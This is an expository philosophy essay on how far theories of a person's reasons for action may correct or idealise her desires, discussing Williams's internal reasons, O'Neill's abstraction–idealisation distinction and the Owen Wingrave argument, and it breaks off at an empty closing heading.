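# Abstraction and idealisation in accounts of what a person has reason to do

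## Reasons, motives and why theories correct what people want

In philosophy, a reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. The fact that a friend is lonely, for example, is a reason to ring her, and the fact that the shop shuts at six is a reason to leave now. Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact a reason for a particular person. According to a long tradition inspired by David Hume, it has to do with what the person wants. The shop's closing time matters far more to someone who wants milk than to someone who doesn't.

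Few philosophers in that tradition take wants at face value, since people sometimes want things because they have misread a label, never tried the alternative, or lost their temper. So philosophers ask what the person would want if she had the facts straight or thought harder, and some also ask what she would want if she had a better character. Each change makes the imagined person a little less like the one who actually has to act. The main dispute is over how much can be changed before the question is no longer about her.

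In everyday use, a "reason" can be either what favours an action or why someone did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls the first kind "normative" and the second "motivating", and gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity may both favour it and be her reason for introducing it. But if she did it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, her motive explains the tax without favouring it. What explains an action can also differ from what motivates it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes, falsely, that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains what he does, and nothing favours the killing.

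A reason can also favour an action without settling that one ought to do it. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone in the room, that is a reason to keep quiet. What one ought to do overall depends on how such reasons weigh against each other, and an outweighed reason is still a reason. But something that would normally be a reason can also fail to be one at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her reason to stay. But if someone coerced the promise out of her, it may give her no reason to go in the first place.

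### The gin and the petrol

The standard argument against taking desires as they stand comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He starts from the crudest theory, which he calls the sub-Humean model because Hume's own views were more complicated. It says that a person has a reason to do something if and only if she has some desire that doing it will serve, or, in another version, that she *believes* doing it will serve. The two versions usually agree, but they disagree about a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Only the second implies that he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

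Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, though he takes the opposite view seriously. If the man drinks it, we can explain why, and the explanation has the same form as it would if the bottle had held gin. This matters to Williams because he thinks that a reason must be something a person could act on, and so something that could explain what that person does. But it is natural to say that the man thinks he has a reason, and very odd to say that he has one. Saying that he has one would treat talk of reasons as only a device for explaining behaviour, when people also use it to work out what to do.

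So he amends the model. A desire gives no reason if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would serve it. The petrol case fits either condition, depending on which desire is considered. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle would disappear if he learned that it was petrol. His desire for gin would remain, but drinking petrol would not satisfy it.

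One might reply that he does have a reason to drink, but that it is outweighed by a much stronger reason not to poison himself. I think the danger is a distraction.

If the bottle held water instead, drinking it would do the man no harm, but he would still gain nothing from it, since he only wants gin. His false belief means that he has no reason to drink, rather than a reason that is outweighed, just as coercion meant that Sarah's promise gave her no reason to keep it.

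It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. The drinker thinks he has a reason that he lacks, and someone else may have a reason she doesn't know about, because she has missed a fact that bears on something she wants. Williams adds that the missing fact has to bear on her action fairly closely and immediately. If the connection is remote, we say only that she would have a reason if she knew the fact. He leaves open where the boundary lies, so even this modest correction requires a judgement about how far to go.

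Philosophers known as perspectivists reject the verdict on the petrol. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* presents their argument through Sam, a drinker who reasonably but falsely believes that he has a gin and tonic in front of him. They argue that Sam acts rationally in drinking, and that people who act rationally act for reasons they really have. Opponents reply that acting rationally requires only reasonable beliefs and conduct in line with them, whether or not anything truly favours the action.

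Much of this looks like a disagreement about which question the word "reason" should be used to answer. A bystander who knows what is in the glass will tell Sam to put it down, and Sam will say that he was wrong. He is unlikely to feel that he has just lost a good reason for drinking petrol. The perspectivist defence also relies on Sam's belief being reasonable, and would be much weaker if he had ignored the smell. So perspectivists don't take Sam's state of mind quite as it stands either.

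### Ways of correcting a desire

Correcting one factual mistake is enough in the petrol case, but other cases need more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple, when he would love the taste if he tried it. Here he lacks the desire because he lacks the experience, which needn't involve a false belief. Sobel is writing about what is good for a person, but he thinks his points extend to reasons for action, and in these cases they seem to.

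In this report, "correction" means any appeal to what someone would want under improved conditions. Sobel lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, Richard Hare and Peter Railton among those who have developed or endorsed accounts of a person's good that rely on it. Many metaethicists call it "idealization", but the philosopher Onora O'Neill uses that word more narrowly, for ascribing to people features that they do not have. She distinguishes this from merely leaving some of their features out of account. Using "correction" for the broader practice avoids confusion with O'Neill's sense of "idealization".

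The mildest correction gives the person true beliefs. In its weak form, it removes the false beliefs that bear on her choice, as people do for each other every day. In its strong form, it supplies full information, which nobody has ever had, including what each of the lives open to her would be like from the inside.

The next condition is valid reasoning, since someone may have all her facts right and fail to put them together. She may want to go to a concert and to see her sister, and assume that she has to choose because she hasn't noticed that she could do one on Friday and the other on Saturday. Vivid imagination is also needed, because a person can know a fact and still not take in what it would be like to live with it. Williams allows for this too. A man may favour some development, picture it more concretely, and no longer want it, and imagination can also give him new desires.

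Appealing to good character differs from correcting a desire through better facts, reasoning or imagination. Consider a man who enjoys humiliating his junior colleagues. He knows how it affects them, he reasons without error, and part of his pleasure comes from imagining their evenings at home in some detail. Better facts, reasoning and imagination may not change his desire. Removing it may require asking what he would want if he were kind, which relies on a view about what is worth wanting. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, calls corrections that rely on such a view substantive and the others procedural, while admitting that the boundary is not trivial to explain.

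### Too little and too much

A theory that corrects what a person wants too little counts her mistakes as reasons, and one that corrects it too much describes someone else. Few would deny this, but the case for a small correction may also support a large one. Williams raised this problem for his own view in a later essay, quoted in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (Sobel 2001). He asked why, if we may alter a person's reasoning and factual beliefs, we should not add prudence and morality as well.

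Some corrections to what a person wants clearly go too far. Sobel imagines an agent who has no interest in counting blades of grass and would acquire one only through radical brain surgery. She would want to count grass after the surgery, but it seems absurd that this should give her a reason to start. A defender of stronger corrections will say that this is because the surgery is no improvement. But an improvement can be just as foreign to the person. An office bully who is told that a kind man in his place would apologise may well agree, but not see why that gives him a reason to do so.

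In a passage that Sobel quotes with approval, Railton states the worry as it applies to a person's good. He says that what is good for someone must be capable of attracting him to some degree, at least if he were rational and aware, and that to think otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The problem is that the proviso about being rational and aware is itself a correction. Sobel's own test is whether a correction brings out what the person genuinely cares about. Giving special authority to the desires a man has on Tuesdays would assume no view about what is worth wanting, but it would be useless, because those desires are no closer to his concerns than the ones he has on Wednesdays.

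Most people think that some acts are wrong whatever the agent wants, and that if an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it. But if reasons depend on actual desires, a dictator has no reason to refrain from a genocide that would serve his desires and frustrate none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), a separate entry on internal and external reasons, treats this clash as the central problem of the field. Some philosophers give up one of the two assumptions about morality. Others deny that reasons depend on actual desires, and one way to do so is to strengthen the correction to people's desires until anyone who met its conditions would want to refrain.

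### Internal and external reasons

The dispute is usually described in Williams's terms. A person has an internal reason to act only if the action would serve something in what Williams calls her motivational set, or S. The set includes loyalties, projects, emotional patterns and dispositions to evaluate as well as desires, and its contents can be selfless or selfish. External reasons, if there are any, hold whatever the set contains. A family claims an external reason when they insist that there is a reason for their son to join the army, knowing that he hates everything about military life and that no reasoning from his own concerns would persuade him. Williams doubts that any such claim is true.

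Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)*, warn that many philosophers use the labels "internal" and "external" the opposite way round, with "internal" meaning internal to morality. The labels also become less clear as theories correct people's desires more heavily. John McDowell ties reasons to what an ideally virtuous person would want, which connects reasons with motivation of a sort, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many people class him as an externalist. When correction is taken to its limit, the connection is empty, because a woman who acted on every reason she has would act on any particular one, whatever her reasons are.

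Philosophers have mostly given one of three answers to the question of how much a theory should correct what a person wants. Williams's answer is to start from the person's own motives and allow whatever she could reach from them by reasoning without error. *Practical reason* (2006), a chapter on his work, quotes the formula he came to prefer, on which she has a reason to act only if a "sound deliberative route" leads from her motivational set to the action. He corrects her factual beliefs and her inferences but does not add prudence or morality from outside.

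Philosophers who follow Aristotle appeal to the practically wise person, or *phronimos*, who has all the virtues and sees correctly what each situation calls for. The reasons this person would see set the standard for everyone else. Someone who could not be argued into seeing them may have a flawed character without having made any mistake in logic.

On the remaining answer, what a person has reason to do depends on what an improved version of that same person, with full information and flawless reasoning, would want her to do, given the actual person's ignorance and weakness of will. The improved self is an adviser, and need not recommend what she would do in her own position.

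## Leaving truths out and adding falsehoods: O'Neill's distinction

Onora O'Neill distinguishes abstraction, which leaves truths about a person out of a description, from idealisation, which adds falsehoods. She thinks that philosophers have confused the two, and that the harm comes from idealisation. A theory idealises if it tells someone to do what she would want if she had full information and flawless reasoning. Nobody has ever had either, and it isn't obvious why a description that fits no one should matter to her. Favara, in *Abstraction and Idealization*, traces the distinction to O'Neill's essay "Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics" (1987). O'Neill set it out again in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989) and in her book *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996).

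To abstract, in O'Neill's sense, is to leave some truths about a thing out of an argument without denying them. Suppose that Maria is a forty-year-old nurse with two children. An argument about what she should do that mentions only her job abstracts from her age and her children, so it doesn't depend on whether she is forty or has children. To idealise is to rely on something that isn't true of her, for example that she never gets tired. Dropping part of a true description always leaves a true one, since a nurse with two children is a nurse, but adding to a true description can make it false.

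O'Neill writes that idealised reasoning makes claims that "hinge on" its objects having certain features. Those features must also be false of the people to whom someone applies the theory. Otherwise every argument with a premise would count as idealised, including an argument about nurses that hinges on Maria's being one. Whether a premise idealises therefore depends on whom the argument is about. "They can all read" may be true of the nurses on Maria's ward but false of humanity. Favara distinguishes two ways to idealise: inventing a trait that nobody has, such as perfect rationality, and ascribing to everyone a trait that only some people have. The second mistake is easier to miss, because the theorist can always point to people who do have the trait.

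### Why reasoning has to abstract

O'Neill was answering critics who thought theories of justice were too abstract. Edmund Burke had complained that the Rights of Man differed from the traditional rights of Englishmen. Two centuries later, feminist philosophers influenced by Carol Gilligan argued that principles that ignored the differences between people left no room for care, which they saw as central to women's moral lives. O'Neill thinks such critics often had a real grievance but were wrong to blame abstraction for it.

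Nobody can avoid abstracting, because every description leaves something out. "This is petrol", for example, omits the brand and the temperature. Mathematicians and physicists abstract far more than moral philosophers do, and people admire them for it. O'Neill adds that accountants and lawyers are often well paid for abstracting.

Abstraction also lets an argument apply to more people. O'Neill's own theory of justice starts from a large and varied group of agents, without assuming that they reason perfectly or can do without each other. She asks which principles all of them could adopt, and argues that deception can't be one of them, because universal deception would destroy the trust that every deceiver needs. Since the argument leaves out sex, wealth and nationality, it applies to people whatever theirs are. It also leaves much undecided, such as whether a particular marriage or employment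 contract rests on deceit, and O'Neill says that people need judgement to apply any principle to a case.

An argument that only abstracts still applies to a real person because its premises remain true of her. If one of its premises is false of her, the argument doesn't support its conclusion about her, even if the conclusion happens to be true. O'Neill's examples include theories of rational choice that assume powers of calculation no human has. She also discusses John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which derives principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own talents or social position. To explain why these people would care about later generations, Rawls suggests treating them as heads or representatives of families. O'Neill objects that this assumes a just family in which one member can speak for the interests of the others. The reasoning doesn't apply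 to households where husbands and wives have conflicting interests, which are the households where women most need a theory of justice.

The ignorance of Rawls's choosers complicates the distinction between abstraction and idealisation. Leaving a woman's social position out of an argument is abstraction, but supposing that she doesn't know it adds a falsehood, because real women know their social position. A theorist can use a false supposition to leave something out, and then it takes some care to work out whether the conclusion depends on the falsehood.

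### How a false description becomes a standard

Suppose a theory assumes that people calmly plan for their old age, and a real woman doesn't. O'Neill thinks that, instead of concluding that the theory is not about her, the theorist tends to take traits that some people have, improve on them, and present the result as what human beings are like. The theory still appears to cover everyone, so people who don't match it come to look "defective or inadequate", and we end up judging them by the description instead of using them to test it.

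O'Neill has in mind poor women in poor countries, who depend on others and have others depending on them. Everyone is dependent and vulnerable to some extent, and she says these women differ from the rest of us only in degree. But comparing them with an imaginary independent agent makes them seem to lack something that a normal person has.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives a similar example about rationality. Many theories count it as irrational to pursue short-term goals at the expense of long-term plans. Work by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir suggests that people living in poverty are liable to think short-term. One could conclude that poverty makes people reason badly, or that philosophers who live comfortably have the wrong theory of how to reason when money is short. The essay leaves the matter open, but we hold people responsible for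 the results of their irrationality, so if the theory is wrong, we blame people unfairly.

Not every standard that people fail to meet began as a false description. Nearly everyone lies at some point, but this doesn't refute a rule against lying, because the rule never implied that people are honest. O'Neill objects to standards that nobody has argued for and that come from assumptions made to keep a model easy to work with. Philosophers who appeal to the practically wise person propose their standard openly, so they can't be accused of hiding it, but they do have to defend it.

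Charles Mills used the distinction to criticise ideal theory, which tries to work out what a just society would be like under favourable assumptions. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, Mills (2005) objected to "the reliance on idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual", a definition quoted in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology*. He wanted political philosophers to attend to actual oppression, such as that based on race, gender and class.

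But if a theorist merely ignores racism, she leaves a truth out, and in O'Neill's terms that is abstraction. Mills needs to show that the theorist's argument relies on there being no racism, which it sometimes does. Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*, describes the ideal part of Rawls's theory as assuming perfect compliance with the rules of justice. A society like that would have no racial injustice to put right, so we can't use an argument that needs the assumption to work out how to put it right in ours.

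Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, doubts that the distinction helps Mills. After studying formal models of injustice, Hancox-Li concludes that either the distinction depends on what the modeller is trying to do, or every model in political theory idealises. Kong (2017), in *"Non-Idealizing Abstraction" as Ideology*, worries instead that the power relations behind oppression also influence whose experiences and interests a theorist takes into account, so a theorist who says nothing false can still leave out people who should be included.

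### Falsehood and improvement

Metaethicists use "idealization" for corrections that improve a person's position, while O'Neill uses it for descriptions that include falsehoods. By her definition, a model in which everyone is purely selfish idealises people even though it makes them worse than they are, despite her frequent talk of "enhanced" versions of people. Telling a man what is in his glass improves his situation without requiring anyone to describe him falsely.

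In *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, Hope (2016) argues that the philosopher Henry Shue confused falsehood with improvement in a well-known paper on torture. Shue credited O'Neill with the idea that idealisation adds something positive to an example while abstraction deletes something negative. Hope replies that this misreads O'Neill and makes no sense anyway, since there is no answer to whether someone who imagines a world without slavery has added freedom or deleted domination. But one can say whether an argument relies on there being no slavery or just doesn't mention it.

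### Three statements about the man with the petrol

Let A be Williams's drinker, who wants a gin and tonic and has mistaken a bottle of petrol for gin.

"A has some aims" is a plain abstraction because it is true but leaves out what the aims are. Anyone with aims can be wrong about how to achieve them, so A can be too. This argument applies to A as he actually is, standing with the bottle.

"A is fully informed" is a clear idealisation. If it were true, nobody could tell A anything he didn't know, and he would have no need to read the label. The actual A could die if he followed advice that he need not read it.

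The claim "A would not drink this if told it was petrol" is harder to classify. It is a correction, because it concerns what A would do if he knew more than he does. But it doesn't imply that A has been told or knows what is in the bottle. It is true of him while he is still ignorant, just as it is true of an unbroken window that it would break if hit by a brick. So by O'Neill's definition it ascribes nothing false to A.

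Philosophers of science face the same difficulty. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and it is exactly true only of gases whose particles have no size and don't interact. Read as a claim about all gases, the law is slightly false. But Jones (2013) reports in *Don't Blame the Idealizations* that some philosophers read it as a conditional, with the unreal conditions in the "if" part and the equation in the "then" part. This reading doesn't imply that any real gas meets those conditions. Jones argues that idealising conditions are never to blame when a hypothesis misrepresents the world, because they help determine what the hypothesis claims.

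The statement about petrol has to be a counterfactual, a claim about what A would do if someone told him. It can't be what logicians call a "material" conditional, which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. If nobody ever tells A about the petrol, the material conditional "if someone tells A, he won't drink it" is true, but so is "if someone tells A, he will drink two glasses", and we learn nothing about A from either. The counterfactual is true because A wants gin and has no wish to drink petrol. It would be false of a man looking for something to poison himself with.

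So this conditional is informative about A. But any idealisation can go into an "if" clause. "A would want to move to Lisbon if he were fully informed" doesn't ascribe full information to A either. If a conditional were always enough to avoid idealisation, O'Neill's distinction would never count against a theory of corrected desires, however extensive the corrections.

Conditionals can be true for different reasons. "He would apologise if he were kind" is true of almost anyone who has humiliated a colleague, and it is true because of what kindness is. We learn very little about the particular man from it, whereas the petrol conditional depends on what A himself wants. Full information is harder to classify, since nobody knows which of his present wants A would keep if he were fully informed.

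"A has no reason to drink this" is an unconditional claim about A as he is, still ignorant of what he is holding. To infer it from the fact that he would refuse if told, a theorist needs the further premise that what he would want if told has authority over him now. That premise may be true, but O'Neill's distinction does not establish it. A theorist who skipped it and treated A as if he already knew, for instance by calling him reckless for drinking, would be idealising in O'Neill's sense.

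### Is leaving something out a way of denying it?

The most direct objection to the distinction is that abstraction is itself a form of idealisation. Lawford-Smith (2010) argues in *Debate: Ideal Theory—A Reply to Valentini* that leaving out a feature of people can be redescribed as asserting that they lack it. A theory that never mentions illness would then be a theory of people who never fall ill. Leaving out a truth would amount to adding its negation, so both methods would produce false descriptions. On Favara's reading, Zofia Stemplowska also denies, in *What's Ideal about Ideal Theory?* (2008), that abstraction and idealisation can be properly told apart.

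Hope sets Lawford-Smith's redescription aside because it contradicts what O'Neill says about bracketing. O'Neill's 1989 paper supports him, since she says there that abstract reasoning depends neither on the presence of the omitted features nor on their absence. Favara, who thinks we should give up the distinction for other reasons, makes the same reply at greater length. "Human beings are x and y" can mean that x and y are all there is to a human being, or that they are among the properties human beings have. Only the first meaning rules out that human beings are also z, and someone who abstracts claims the second.

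This seems right as a point of logic, but the objection has some force because arguments about reasons are rarely deductions. The argument "Sarah promised to visit her mother, so she has a reason to go" has a true premise and doesn't mention how the promise came about. If someone coerced her into promising, the conclusion may be false. Adding a true premise can never spoil a valid deduction, but adding that Sarah was coerced would spoil this argument, because it relies on the unstated assumption that she wasn't. Abstraction is therefore more likely to mislead in practical reasoning than O'Neill suggests.

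We can test whether an omission is abstraction or idealisation by putting the missing truth back and checking whether the argument still holds. The argument about Sarah's promise still holds if we add her age, but fails if we add the coercion. Rawls's treatment of families fails once we add that husbands and wives can have conflicting interests, so O'Neill was right to call it idealisation.

Favara's own objection is that the distinction is sound but of little use. Countless true things can be said about any person, and a rule against saying false ones doesn't help anyone choose among them. The average height of adults, for example, is a fact with no place in a theory of justice. Borrowing from Amartya Sen, Favara separates a "description of a thing" from a "good description to give", and whether a description is good to give depends on its purpose. Martha Nussbaum, for instance, agrees with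 O'Neill about avoiding idealisation but thinks that O'Neill's bare account of agents leaves out too much. Nussbaum would begin with the aspects of life without which people could not regard their lives as fully human.

Favara adds that false descriptions can be useful, and takes two examples from Stemplowska. Supposing that human nature is more malleable than it is may show how far our idea of justice depends on its actual limits, and a false supposition can also help to clarify how two principles are related. Favara therefore thinks we should ask whether a description suits the theory's purpose, which depends only partly on whether the description is true.

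O'Neill could accept much of that. As Favara acknowledges, O'Neill doesn't object to frictionless motion in physics and allows that economists have learned something from idealised models. She rejects idealisation only in practical reasoning. If the purpose is to find out what a particular person has reason to do, the description should be true of that person, so the two approaches will mostly agree on idealisation. Favara's point about abstraction is harder to answer, because "A wants the drink in front of him" is true but leaves out the one fact A needs.

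Hope defends O'Neill's ban by arguing that reflection on justice and morality is itself practical, and that practical reasoning can't support many of the idealisations philosophers use. Someone who asks what to do needs an answer she can act on, and needs to see why it is the answer. Fletcher (2016), reporting on a seminar Hope gave on the subject in *Political Theory Research Group seminar series*, records him as saying that what can move people depends on their concepts, which vary with time and place and which a theorist can't idealise away. Readers objected that Hope was assuming that some kinds of moral realism are false, namely those on which we discover moral truths much as we discover other facts. He replies that he means to open up a way of rejecting those views, and admits that it needs a lot more work. Realists of this kind can go on idealising until that work is done.

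### Do idealisations have to be removable?

Physicists generally accept treating the Earth as a point when they calculate its path around the Sun. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, ask what justifies this. The usual answer goes back to Ernan McMullin, who held in 1985 that scientists justify a false assumption by showing that they can remove it. John Earman proposed a similar rule, that no effect counts as genuine if it disappears when one removes the idealisations.

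Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom shows how this works. Bohr treated the nucleus as stationary and ignored relativity, although electrons in low orbits move at an appreciable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity to the model. His version gave more accurate energy levels, explained fine details of the hydrogen spectrum, and reduced to Bohr's model when the electron moved slowly compared with light. So Bohr's results hadn't depended on ignoring relativity, at least in that range.

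Critics reply that scientists rarely undo their idealisations like this. Angela Potochnik argues that some idealisations are permanent because scientists don't aim to remove them. For Michael Weisberg, the ultimate goal of removing idealisations is a complete representation of the system, which nobody has. Luo and Chua agree that no one could meet that demand, but think it was never a sensible one. Sommerfeld's model of the atom still had a proton with no internal structure, but they think it was enough that the model was more realistic than Bohr's and that the two agreed within known limits. On their view, scientists have to check an idealisation against something less idealised, but they needn't be able to remove it fully.

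Some of this carries over to reasons. If a theory appeals to what A would want with full information, one can ask what he would want if he knew one more relevant fact, then two, then ten. If the answer soon stops changing, the appeal to full information was a harmless exaggeration. If it keeps changing, it is hard to see what we could learn about the actual A from the fully informed one. Unlike facts, though, the electron's speed is a single quantity that physicists can imagine shrinking smoothly. A man may want to go to a restaurant when he hears about the fish, lose interest when he hears that it has sold out, and want to go again when he learns that an old friend is eating there. Any further fact might change his mind, so what he wants when nearly fully informed may differ greatly from what he would want with full information.

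Physicists could also compare Bohr's prediction of the Rydberg constant, which helps to fix the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, with existing measurements. Nobody has an independent measurement of what A has reason to do. This lack is one ground for attacking the claim that moral theory may idealise in the way science does, as Hope thinks philosophers should in *Political Philosophy as Practical Philosophy*. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the discovery of Neptune showed that the mistake was to assume there was no planet beyond it. But if a woman learns more and more and still doesn't want what a theory predicts she would want, the theory's defender can always say that she doesn't know enough yet.

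## Williams: reasoning from the motives a person has

Williams wrote in a 2001 postscript that a person A has a reason to φ, where φ stands for any action, only if a sound deliberative route leads from A's motivational set (S) to A's φ-ing. The route is sound if A relies on no false beliefs, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and imagines the possible outcomes properly.

On Williams's view, a person can have a reason to do something without having actually reasoned from her motives to doing it. A woman who has never thought about her pension may have a reason to pay into one, provided that her own concerns would lead her to do so if she did think about it. If nothing she cares about would lead her to pay into one, she has no such reason, even if her accountant feels strongly that she should.

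### What S contains

One woman's motivational set, S, might include loyalty to her old school, a half-finished novel, a dread of being shouted at, and a tendency to think less of people who are rude to waiters. Williams sometimes calls all of these "desires", merely for convenience. They needn't be about her. For example, she may want someone to cure malaria without minding who does it. Some Romantic artists, by contrast, have projects that they must carry out themselves. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz 2024) gives Wagner as an example.

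In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams sets out four propositions about internal reasons. The first and most basic is that a claim about someone's internal reasons is false if her subjective motivational set (S) contains no suitable motive. The second is that a false belief can stop a motive from giving her a reason, and the third is that she can be wrong about what her reasons are. The petrol case illustrates both. The fourth is that she can discover her internal reasons by deliberating.

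People can also be ignorant of their own motives. Suppose a man resents his brother without realising it, and keeps breaking the plates his brother gave him. His resentment may explain why he breaks them, but Williams thinks a hidden motive gives someone a reason to act only if the action could answer a question about what to do that arises partly from that motive. Breaking the plates may symbolise what the man wants, but it isn't a sensible way to get it.

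Williams also thinks that S shouldn't include a person's needs, because someone can lack all interest in getting what he needs, even after thinking it over with the facts in front of him. Williams accepts that a sick man has no internal reason to take his medicine if he really doesn't care about his health and nothing else he cares about depends on it. But he points out that we could rarely know that a man was like that. When we go on telling the man that he has a reason to take it, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to get well.

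### What deliberation can do

Williams thought that discovering a means to an end was not yet practical reasoning, although critics often accuse him of reducing practical reasoning to such discoveries. Someone who learns that a ferry goes to Skye has so far learned only a fact about the ferry. She reasons practically when she concludes that she has reason to take it because it is the cheapest or most pleasant way of getting somewhere she wants to go. Her other motives affect this conclusion, since they help to determine what she finds pleasant and how much she minds about the fare.

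A person can also deliberate about when to pursue her projects, for example by going to a concert on Friday and visiting her sister on Saturday. If she can't fit in both, she has to consider which matters more to her. Williams denies that this requires some common good, such as pleasure, that each project would yield in a measurable amount. Sometimes an aim is too vague to act on. People who want an entertaining evening have to decide what would count as one before they can look for the means to it.

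Imagination can remove a person's desires or create new ones. Other people can help with this, and Williams notes that such changes matter in politics as well as in private life. So a person's set of motives, S, is not fixed, and she may reason her way to a desire she would not have expected. Williams deliberately leaves the outer limit of such reasoning vague.

### Why he corrects facts but not character

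Williams returned to the subject in "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989) because he had come to think that people easily misunderstood his view. He explained there that he corrects a person's beliefs and reasoning, but doesn't add prudence or morality to their motives, because every rational deliberator already has "a general interest in being factually and rationally correctly informed" (quoted in Finlay 2009, *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*).

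Someone who asks which bus goes to the station wants to know which bus really goes there, so correcting her gives her something she was already looking for. She can want this without caring about her old age or about other passengers. If she does care about them, as most people do, those concerns are in her S and affect her reasons in the ordinary way. Williams objects only to adding such concerns to the S of someone who lacks them.

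This partly explains why it matters to the man who mistakes petrol for gin that he would put the glass down if someone told him what was in it. He wants gin, and he wants to be right about whether he has it. A kinder man's view of how to treat junior colleagues doesn't matter to an office bully in the same way, because the bully has no wish to be guided by it.

Williams allows for exceptions to the interest in truth. A woman who may have inherited a fatal disease might prefer not to be tested and to plan her life without knowing. Her wish not to know is one of her motives, so she is hardly a counterexample to the idea that reasons start from a person's motives (S). But her case suggests that the interest in truth is one motive among others. Williams can't treat it as a rule that binds people whatever they want, because such a rule would look very like an external reason.

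### Owen Wingrave

Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten made into an opera, hates military life. All his male ancestors were soldiers, and his family claim that he has an external reason to join the army.

Williams starts his argument against such reasons from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on. If Owen acted for the reason his family describe, that reason would help explain what he did. But the truth of their claim can't explain his action by itself, because if the claim is true at all, it was already true when he had no wish to enlist. Something in Owen's mind has to change, and the obvious candidate is that he comes to believe what his family say.

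Suppose Owen comes to believe that his family's tradition of military honour is a reason for him to join the army. Williams grants that this belief could move him, since someone who holds it will also tend to admire soldiers and feel ashamed of shirking. But Owen would then have a suitable motive in his motivational set, S, and so an internal reason to enlist. We can't infer from this whether he had a reason to enlist before he changed.

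Williams considers how Owen might come to believe his family's claim that he has a reason to enlist. They could persuade him with a stirring speech, but a defender of external reasons requires more. Owen must acquire the motive because he comes to believe the claim, and he must come to believe it because he is thinking about the matter correctly. Williams infers that the external claim must imply roughly that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever he wanted to begin with.

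Williams sees no way for this to be true, because Owen has no motive from which he could reason his way to the new one. If he had such a motive, the reason would already have been internal.

A defender might reply that every rational person has a general desire to do whatever there is reason to do. Once Owen believed there was a reason to enlist, this desire would motivate him to do so. Williams thinks this only postpones the problem, because it does not explain what Owen would be believing or how it could be true. With that general desire, he would be just as ready to join a circus if someone convinced him there was a reason to. Finlay compares the reply to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

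Williams concludes that external claims are false, or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. Often the speaker is being optimistic about what the other person really cares about, and sometimes he only means that things would be better if the other person acted differently. Williams calls it "bluff" to also imply that Owen is irrational. He later agreed with McDowell that he had put too much weight on the word "irrational", but he didn't withdraw the argument.

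Williams also points out that the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would bring Owen round. He intends this as a difficulty for defenders of external reasons, who would presumably say that the family are wrong about Owen but use the word "reason" in the usual way. But it is also awkward for Williams, because if the family mean something else, showing that rational deliberation wouldn't bring Owen round doesn't show that their claim is false.

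### The premises that critics reject

Finlay sets out the argument as most commentators understand it. Applied to Owen, it runs like this:

1. The family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist only if believing in it could motivate him to enlist.
2. Believing in it could motivate him only if something in his S could bring this about.
3. If the tradition is an external reason, nothing in his S could bring this about.
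4. So the tradition is not an external reason, and since the same goes for anything else, there are no external reasons.

On one reading of "could", the belief would motivate Owen if he were ideally rational. Many philosophers then find the first premise too obvious to dispute, because they think a rational person responds to reasons, but they reject the second. An ideally rational Owen might have concerns that the actual Owen lacks, and lacking them may be exactly what is wrong with him. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected in 1986 that Williams assumed a narrow view of reason, on which reason alone can't determine what anyone should want. McDowell has a related objection, that Owen might come to see the reason through conversion, without any argument.

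Alternatively, "could" may mean that the belief would motivate Owen if he deliberated soundly from his actual S. This fits what Williams wrote much better, but it makes the first premise the doubtful one. Most people suppose that someone can have a moral reason, or a reason to look after his own future, even if sound deliberation would never move him. Russ Shafer-Landau objects that the premise assumes what is in dispute, and an undecided reader would have little reason to accept it.

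Critics also disagree about what belongs in S. If it contains only desires and closely similar states, the second premise depends on the Humean doctrine that no belief can move anyone without a desire. Jay Wallace replies that the doctrine is a claim about causes, and that nobody can rule out in advance that reflection alone might cause a new motive. Even if all motivation involves desire, deliberation might produce a desire that does not derive from existing ones.

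If S includes every disposition to be moved by anything, the second premise is secure, but Williams's opponents can accept it. Derek Parfit pointed out that a believer in external reasons can concede that anyone who reaches a decision by deliberating must have been capable of reaching it. Korsgaard goes further and accepts that if pure reason can move us, our capacity to be moved by it is part of S. Williams said he had no basic disagreement with her about this. So if she could show that every reasoning creature has a motive to be moral, he would have to accept that everyone has an internal reason to be moral.

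This makes Williams's view more modest than its reputation suggests. He allows that there may be reasons everyone has, but thinks that whoever claims there are some has to find the motive, or the power of reasoning, that would lead each person to them.

### Finlay's alternative

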